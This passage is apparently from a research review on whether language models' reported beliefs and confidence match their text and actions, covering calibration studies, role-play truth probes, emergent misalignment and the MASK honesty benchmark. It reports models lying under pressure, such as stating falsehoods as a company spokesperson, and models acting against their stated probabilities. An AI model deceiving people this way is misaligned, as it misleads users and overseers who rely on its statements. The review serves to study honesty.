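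Some researchers still defend fixed options. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that these options make millions of answers comparable at a reasonable cost, and cites evidence that models lean in the same political direction on different questionnaires. This agreement doesn't show that essays would lean the same way, and the paper limits its conclusions to answers on the test. Didenko and colleagues also chose fixed options. In their test, scores could shift by more than 20 per cent of the scale, but the ranking of twenty models stayed mostly the same when the topic or role changed. They also tested eleven of the models in Russian and at a second sampling temperature, and the ranking of those models stayed mostly the same too. These results support ranking models by their choices, but they don't show whether essays would produce the same ranking.

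### Does the wording match the confidence a model reports?

A model can also report how sure it is of its answer. If it reports 60 per cent confidence that Canberra is the capital of Australia and then writes that the capital is definitely Canberra, the text gives the same answer but overstates the reported confidence. To check for this, researchers need to know how much confidence readers infer from words such as "definitely" or "probably".

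Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages to give a confidence range for each of 560 hedged answers. They then compared four measures of confidence in 23 versions of open-weight models: the probability of the chosen option letter, how often the model repeated its answer in ten attempts, the percentage it stated, and the confidence readers would infer from its wording. They scored each measure by its expected calibration error. To calculate this, they grouped answers by confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its answers that were right, weighted by group size.

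On multiple-choice questions, the letter probabilities had the smallest error and the stated percentages the largest, with hedged wording in between. This only partly reverses the earlier lesson about first tokens, because these questions have right answers and so draw few refusals, and because on a smaller set of open questions the average probability of the answer's tokens did worse than the wording (0.54 against 0.49). The error for letter probabilities also rose from 0.11 to 0.28 when the model produced them together with hedged wording.

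Terranova and colleagues conclude that the different kinds of confidence do not align. However, their scores measure how well each kind matches the truth, not how well the percentage matches the wording of the same answer. Two signals can have quite different calibration errors and still rise and fall together.

Perhaps models use hedges in a private but consistent way, as a model could with the labels in CBC. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence $s$ by sampling $K$ more answers $R_k$ to the same question and counting how many contradicted it:

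$$\mathrm{conf}(s) = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[R_k \text{ contradicts } s\big]$$

The private meaning of "I think" is the model's average confidence in the sentences where it wrote "I think". Within one task, these meanings predicted GPT-5's confidence in new sentences with an average error of 0.11. When Liu and Cohan applied the meanings from one task to another, the error rose to 0.26. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose only from 0.08 to 0.12, but that model's hedges all stood for nearly the same confidence, which made its confidence easy to predict.

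Most models seemed to rank their hedges in a similar order across tasks, but much of that similarity came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. Without the unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Readers can probably learn something from whether these models hedge, but much less from which hedge they use.

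Even the presence of a hedge is a weak sign of error when nobody has asked the model to express doubt. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, once in full and once with a key detail missing. For example, a question that named Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models hedged in 25 per cent of their wrong answers and 11 per cent of their right ones. Using hedges to tell a wrong answer from a right one would therefore work 56 per cent of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Wrong answers contained hedges only slightly more often when the missing detail forced a model to guess than when it did not (27 against 22 per cent), a difference that could be chance.

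Hedging was also difficult to label. When the two human raters first scored how certain each answer sounded, their kappa was only 0.50. They agreed perfectly after rereading the definitions and scoring the answers again, which shows that raters can learn the definitions but not that ordinary readers would apply them.

A high rate of agreement between stated confidence and wording would not mean much by itself. If a model nearly always reports high confidence and rarely hedges, the two will usually match by default, just as labels and descriptions do when one class dominates. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which models' stated confidence averaged 94 per cent, regardless of how good their explanations were. The stated confidence and the wording could both come from a habit of sounding sure. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods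 for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that reported confidence may reflect a learned style of communication.

A direct test would have the model state a percentage and write a sentence in the same output, then ask readers who see only the sentence to estimate the percentage. Existing prompts tend to elicit the two separately. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), for example, uses one prompt to get a score and another to get hedged wording. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) provides a table for comparing percentages with wording, based on a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 expressions from "impossible" to "definite".

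Such a test could not require an exact match. In Terranova and colleagues' data, the average English speaker gave each hedged answer a range 23 percentage points wide, so a model that reports 60 per cent and writes "probably" may be as consistent as it can be in English. Each language would also need its own table. Japanese speakers read less confidence into the most certain answers than speakers of the other six languages did, and Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the least certain ones.

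## Does agreement show that the model holds the belief?

A model's response can agree with the belief it reported earlier simply because the model is continuing the text. Once "Very bad job" is in the context, a paragraph condemning the European Union's climate policy is a likely continuation, whether the model wrote those three words or someone else typed them. Similarly, a person assigned an opinion at random can write a speech supporting it, and we can't learn from the speech what the person thought beforehand.

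### Forcing the report and reversing the order

One test is to insert each possible report in turn and let the model write only the response. On the climate question, a researcher would start some outputs with "Very bad job", others with "Somewhat good job", and so on, then count the share $f(b)$ of responses that express the inserted opinion $b$. If $p(b)$ is the share of runs in which the model reports $b$ on its own, then its ordinary score on this question is

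$$\mathrm{BPC} = \sum_b p(b)\,f(b)$$

The same $f(b)$ applies to chosen and inserted reports, because the probabilities of the next words depend on the text and not on who wrote it. Forcing a report therefore doesn't change how a model responds to that report. It shows how the model responds to reports it would rarely make, which hardly affect ordinary BPC. (A model that reasons before it answers is an exception, because an inserted report may contradict the reasoning or replace it.)

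Suppose two models each report "Somewhat good job" in 90 runs out of 100 and "Very bad job" in the other 10.

| Model | Responses that match "Somewhat good job" | Responses that match "Very bad job" | Ordinary BPC | Score with each report forced equally often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows any report | 90% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Always writes approvingly | 100% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.50 |

If a model writes text to match any reported belief, its agreement comes from the context, and it would have argued just as readily for the opposite view. A simulated survey respondent should do this, and the preference term in GDPO trains models to do it. The better this training works, the less we can infer from a model's agreement about any opinion of its own.

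The model that always writes approvingly may be unable to write anything else, even though it looks more like someone with a settled view. If it can write a harsh speech for a debate when asked, yet still praises the Union after a forced answer of "Very bad job", lack of skill does not explain the praise.

Researchers can also have the model write its response first and then report a belief. High agreement would then show mainly that the model can recognise the opinion in a text, which is the judge's task. Comparing the opinions in the responses under the two orders is more informative. If 56 per cent of responses are mildly approving when the report comes first, but 96 per cent are when the response comes first, reporting first led the model to express a wider variety of opinions than it otherwise would have. If the proportions are the same, the report had little effect on the overall mix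 of opinions.

When a model gives its report and its response in the same conversation, it can copy whichever came first. Asking for them in separate conversations prevents this. A model that picked its opinion at random in each conversation, in the survey's proportions, would agree with itself in only about 38 per cent of cases on the climate question, even if each output was perfectly consistent. A model with a stable opinion should agree with itself much more often.

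*Project Ariadne* (2026) applies the forcing idea to the reasoning of AI agents. It replaces one reasoning step with a contradictory one, lets the agent continue, and compares the new answer with the original. If the answer changes, the step affected it. This doesn't show that the agent believed the original step, just as a response that agrees with an inserted report doesn't show that the model believes the report.

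### A model that plays Darwin

Challenging a forced claim can reveal more about whether the model believes it. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) challenged claims made by models playing 15 historical personas. Ten were real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, the researchers compiled 120 false statements that the person would probably have believed and 120 on similar topics that the person would have rejected. For example, Darwin would probably have believed that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves.

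They looked for belief in three ways:

- **Truth probe.** A truth probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The researchers trained probes on 800 true and 800 false statements.
- **Challenge test.** They put a claim into the model's mouth and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A judge recorded whether the model defended the claim.
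- **Generalisation test.** They asked a further question whose answer depended on the claim, and the judge recorded whether the model reasoned from it.

To compare probes, they rescaled the raw score $r(s)$ of each statement:

$$c(s) = \frac{r(s)-\bar r_{\text{false}}}{\bar r_{\text{true}}-\bar r_{\text{false}}}$$

The average false statement then scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. The lift is the change in $c(s)$ that training produces.

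The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B. Persona SFT trained the model on 300 question-and-answer pairs in the character's voice. Character training used a written description of the character's outlook, applied DPO to favor in-character answers over out-of-character ones, and then trained the model on the character's descriptions of itself. For comparison, the researchers included emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly well beyond that subject.

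| Training | Lift towards "true" | Claims defended | Claims used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona SFT | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is only roughly comparable because it uses different claims. Its lift covers statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible, while its other figures cover false claims on 13 topics.

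After persona SFT, the model identified itself as the character 98.4 per cent of the time, but it defended only about one in seven of the character's mistaken claims. It often retracted a claim while staying in character. If such a model reported that the aether carries light and then explained how, BPC would count a match, even though one sceptical question would usually make the model retract the claim.

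The defence rate also measures how easily a model gives way to challenges in general. The same model defended only 64.9 per cent of true statements that the character would have accepted, so the challenge alone made it abandon about a third of them. It defended 0.5 per cent of the falsehoods that the character would have rejected. The misaligned model defended 35 per cent of ordinary truths and 56 per cent of harmful falsehoods, but it would be odd to conclude that it believed few ordinary truths.

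Sturgeon and colleagues warn that a truth probe may track how coherent a statement is, or how likely it is to appear in text, instead of belief. Their own figures give some reason for concern. After persona SFT, the characters' mistaken beliefs scored 0.43 on the rescaled measure, an increase of only 0.05. They must therefore have scored about 0.38 before persona SFT, more than a third of the way to "true". Many of these statements were once respectable science, so the probe may be responding partly to how plausible they sound.

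The paper calls the +0.124 figure for character training a lift in one place, but elsewhere describes it as a gap between the falsehoods the character would believe and those the character would reject. The researchers measured it at layer 30. In a separate check, a probe trained on plain statements did no better than chance around that layer once the statements were in chat format. At layer 56, where the probe ranked a true statement above a false one 92 per cent of the time, the gap was +0.201. Character training therefore probably changed the model's representation of these claims, but it is unclear by how much.

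The probe and the challenge test agreed to some extent. After persona SFT, the model defended about 7 per cent of claims whose probe score was one standard deviation below average and about 27 per cent of those one standard deviation above. The correlation was 0.21, so probe scores account for about 4 per cent of the variation in whether the model defended a claim.

All these claims are about facts, and "many experts disagree" is a weaker reason to abandon an opinion about how well the European Union has done. Researchers could instead give a model arguments for and against its reported opinion. It would be a better sign of belief if strong counterarguments changed the model's opinion more often than weak ones, and arguments in favour did not make the model abandon it. Keeping the opinion regardless would not be a sign of belief, since reasonable people change their minds when they hear a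 good argument.

### A belief that spreads beyond its training data

Persona SFT changed what Llama said much more than what it would maintain. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that training on a few hundred short texts can have much wider effects when the belief is about oneself. They wrote reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from six points of view: worthless, worthy, unlovable, lovable, incapable and capable. Words that named the belief appeared in at most 1.2 per cent of the replies.

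The researchers trained ten models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on each belief separately. They then tested the models with a questionnaire written by clinicians on topics the training had not covered, such as how the respondent copes, what they remember and how they explain events. Each question had six possible replies, one for each belief, and the researchers counted the reply with the highest probability per token as the model's answer. The share of answers that fitted the trained belief rose from the chance level of 16.7 per cent to between 31 and 41 per cent. Training on neutral reactions did not have this effect.

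The belief also affected unrelated tasks. When the models were allowed to answer "I don't know" to factual questions, those trained as incapable did so more often than those trained as capable. On questions that both could answer correctly, the models trained as incapable said "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often. This is good evidence that a belief can carry over to other tasks, because the training data contained no such questions.

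The spread was limited. Models trained as unlovable did not behave in a clearly distinctive way, and the trained belief depended little on the situation. When the researchers subtracted each reply's score under a neutral opening, the shift in Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 22 points to 6.1 and no longer favoured the trained belief in particular. The model seems to have learned a general preference for certain kinds of reply more than a way of interpreting particular events.

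Wu and colleagues also put the belief in the prompt, without any training, and reproduced the effects on behaviour in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. Carry-over alone therefore cannot distinguish a belief from a role the model is playing, because playing a role well also affects answers to questions that the description of the role does not mention.

### Do the model's decisions fit its report?

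If a doctor says that a patient probably has pneumonia but consistently treats such patients as healthy, we doubt that the doctor believes the diagnosis. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested language models for this kind of mismatch. They asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition, then asked it what to do in a separate conversation, so its earlier answer was not in the context when it made the decision.

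They required two things of the reported probability. It should contain everything relevant that the decision reveals about the patient's condition. If $x$ is the patient's description, $p(x)$ the reported probability, $a$ the chosen action and $\theta$ the true condition, then

$$a \perp \theta \mid p(x)$$

Once we know the reported probability, also knowing the action should not help us predict whether the patient is ill. The report should also guide the action. When the choice is whether to treat, the model should treat a larger share of patients at higher reported probabilities.

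Suppose a model reports a 30 per cent chance of illness for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them are ill, so its reports are well calibrated. It treats 50 of the patients. If 20 of the treated patients are ill but only 10 of the untreated ones, the model has picked out patients who were more likely to be ill, even though it reported the same probability for everyone.

The researchers prove that a model passes both tests if and only if a nearly rational agent with the reported belief could have made the same decisions. "Nearly rational" allows for some randomness, and the proof does not assume particular goals. Across four medical settings, the models' decisions contained information that their reports lacked, but the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. The small discrepancy is encouraging for reported probabilities, but the tests can only show that a model acts as if it held the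 belief.

An earlier study, *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025), found much larger discrepancies. The researchers asked seven models to estimate the probability of future events listed on the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed them the market's odds and asked them to bet in line with their beliefs. A model that gives an event a 60 per cent probability should bet against it if the market's probability is 70 per cent. No model in any setup placed more than 79 per cent of its bets on the side its stated belief favoured.

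A model that learned something from the market's odds and raised its estimate from 60 to 68 per cent should still bet against the event, so partial learning of this kind can't explain a bet on the wrong side. Most of the models also bet correctly on simple cases such as a coin toss. The sides they chose under two different payoff rules correlated at roughly 85 to 90 per cent, so the bets were not random, but they followed something other than the reported probabilities.

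Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong and measured whether they defended confident answers more often than doubtful ones. A score of +1 means the defence rate always rises with confidence, and −1 means it always falls. GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. On one set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 when the researchers read its confidence from token probabilities, but +0.64 when they measured how often it repeated its answer. The same behaviour can therefore look consistent or inconsistent depending on which measure of confidence counts as the model's report. Much stronger models have since replaced all seven models tested, so the exact scores matter less than their dependence on the measure.

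### Statements under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which tests honesty, also keeps the report and the later statement in separate conversations. Each of its 1,500 examples gives a model some incentive to state a falsehood, such as a job as a company's spokesperson. The researchers ask the model about the fact three times under neutral conditions, and add two related questions if the fact is a yes-or-no matter. If the answers are consistent, the researchers treat them as the model's belief, $B$. The model then makes a statement, $S$, under pressure, which counts as a lie if $S \neq B$.

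They found it unreliable to ask a judge directly whether the statement matched the belief. Instead, the judge identifies the answer each text gives, and a program compares the two. On 150 examples, the automated result agreed with manual labels 86.4 per cent of the time. These findings further support having the BPC judge identify the opinion without seeing the report.

In the original results, GPT-4o lied in 44.5 per cent of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to lie more often. Later models have done much better, though the improvement is uneven. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses a private set of 500 examples, lists a top honesty score of 96.3 per cent and a score of 95.3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* reports that, of seven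 newer models tested, two were far more honest than the old trend predicts, but several were on or below the trend line.

The score is the share of cases in which the model did not lie, so it also includes evasive statements and cases where the model had no consistent belief. Scale Labs puts these at roughly 25 to 35 per cent of cases for each model. The top model, which scored 96 per cent, may therefore have stated its belief openly in only about 61 to 71 per cent of cases.

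Developers can also change the score directly. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that training the model to be honest reduced lying, as measured by MASK, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* includes a version of the test called MASK-Rectified. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), altering the activations of Llama 3.3 70B as it generated text raised its score from 53.6 per cent to as much as 81.2 per cent. So how often the same model contradicts its neutral answers can depend on a setting that has no obvious connection with its factual knowledge.

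MASK gives better evidence than BPC that a statement and a belief are connected, because the model cannot just continue its own report. But it still assumes that the model's neutral answer is its real belief. A model that denies a known fact while playing a spokesperson may be lying or following an instruction to play a part. Ren and colleagues built the intent to mislead into the scenarios and did not test for it separately. They followed GPT-4o's statements with a question designed to take it out of its role, and its answer about whether it had lied matched their label in 83.6 per cent of cases. Like Darwin's mistakes in the role-play experiments, this suggests that the facts were still available to the model while it played the part.

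The benchmark leaves out opinions. A researcher could compare neutral and pressured answers to the climate question in the same way, but a change would be harder to interpret. A model that describes the European Union more favorably to an EU official may be lying, playing along or changing its view.

### Knowing the rule for assertion

A model that understands what assertion requires might keep its own assertions in line with its beliefs. Zheng and colleagues tested part of this idea with Moore's paradox, giving 12 models sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that," spoken by a character named Robin.

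The models mostly ranked these sentences as people do, above outright contradictions and below ordinary sentences. When Robin was only reading the first half from a worksheet, acceptance of these sentences rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning turned on and 40 with it off. Acceptance of ordinary sentences rose by only 6 and 15 points.

The researchers then asked each model to rate how likely Robin was to say various things in a given situation and, separately, how likely each situation was given what she had said. A model that interpreted speech by thinking about the speaker would give matching answers. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but does not believe it. Most models indicated that she would say it was unsafe and would not say the paradoxical sentence. But when given that sentence, many of the same models accepted this situation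 as a possible explanation for it.

Such mismatches became more common when the models reasoned. Depending on the model family, the models accepted between 27 and 58 per cent of the situations in which, by their own ratings, Robin would not have said the sentence. Each model's rate is based on at most 12 situations, so one situation can change it considerably. The models may also have been more permissive when they interpreted a sentence than when they predicted one. But the reasoning traces suggest that they relied on a rule they already knew, since the Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 per cent of theirs. Zheng and colleagues caution that traces may not reflect how a model reaches its judgement.

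These questions are all about Robin, so they don't test whether the models have beliefs. The answers do show that a model can learn that asserting something implies believing it without applying this consistently. Agreement between a report and a response could likewise be a pattern learned from the many texts whose authors don't contradict themselves.

### What would count as believing?

Many of these researchers define belief by behaviour. Ren and colleagues count an answer as a belief if the model gives it without pressure and its answers to related questions are consistent with it. Wu and colleagues call a pattern of responses a belief if it behaves the way a psychological theory says beliefs do. Sturgeon and colleagues, who also use probes, refer to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating a system as having beliefs because this helps to predict what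 it does.

There is a good argument that behaviour is enough evidence of belief. We attribute beliefs to other people without examining their brains, and a hidden state that never affected what they said or did would explain nothing. If a model gives the same opinion in separate conversations, defends it sensibly, reasons from it and acts on it, it is hard to see what further evidence we should require.

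A model's reports and text can also agree because it is playing a role. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, a description in the prompt was enough to reproduce most of the effects, and few people would say that the description made the model believe it was incapable. The best response to this objection is to test models in more settings. An opinion that depends on the prompt should disappear when the prompt is removed, but Wu and colleagues' trained models kept 44 to 88 per cent of the shift when they answered without the counselling prompt used in training, or as an ordinary assistant. If a model kept up a supposed role whatever the circumstances and consequences, there would be little reason to call it acting.

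This reply works better in theory than in practice, because any real set of tests is finite and developers can train for it. A model that had learned to defend whatever claim it had just made would pass the challenge test on every subject. It might also pass the generalisation test if its training included questions of that kind.

Looking inside the model may reveal differences that the challenge test misses. Character training and emergent misalignment led Llama 3.3 70B to defend its claims at similar rates, 62 and 56 per cent, but the probe found a larger shift after emergent misalignment. If the probe measures how far a model represents its claims as true, the two trained models differ in this respect.

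However, a probe can't establish what belief is, because people choose what it is trained to detect. As Yamin and colleagues point out, training a probe requires labelled examples, which bring in information from outside the model. The probe learns a feature of the activations that separates those examples, and that feature could be truth, plausibility or familiarity. The main reason to call this feature belief is that it predicts which claims the model will defend and reason from, but so far it predicts them weakly.

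Researchers who look for evidence inside a model don't have to rely on correlations. Wu and colleagues estimated the direction in which training on a belief had moved a model's activations, using only the kind of question used in that training. When they added this direction to the activations of a model that hadn't been trained on the belief, its answers to other kinds of question moved towards the belief. The largest shifts were 30 to 60 per cent of those from training. This is much stronger evidence than a probe score that the internal feature matters, but the researchers still measured success by a change in the model's choices.

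The behavioural view therefore seems closer to right about what "belief" should mean for a model. Internal evidence can still help predict behaviour that nobody has tested, especially when a developer may have trained the model on the tests. This evidence is harder to get for survey opinions than for facts. Researchers can train a truth probe on factual statements because they know which ones are true, but no one can label "Somewhat good job" as the true answer to the climate question.
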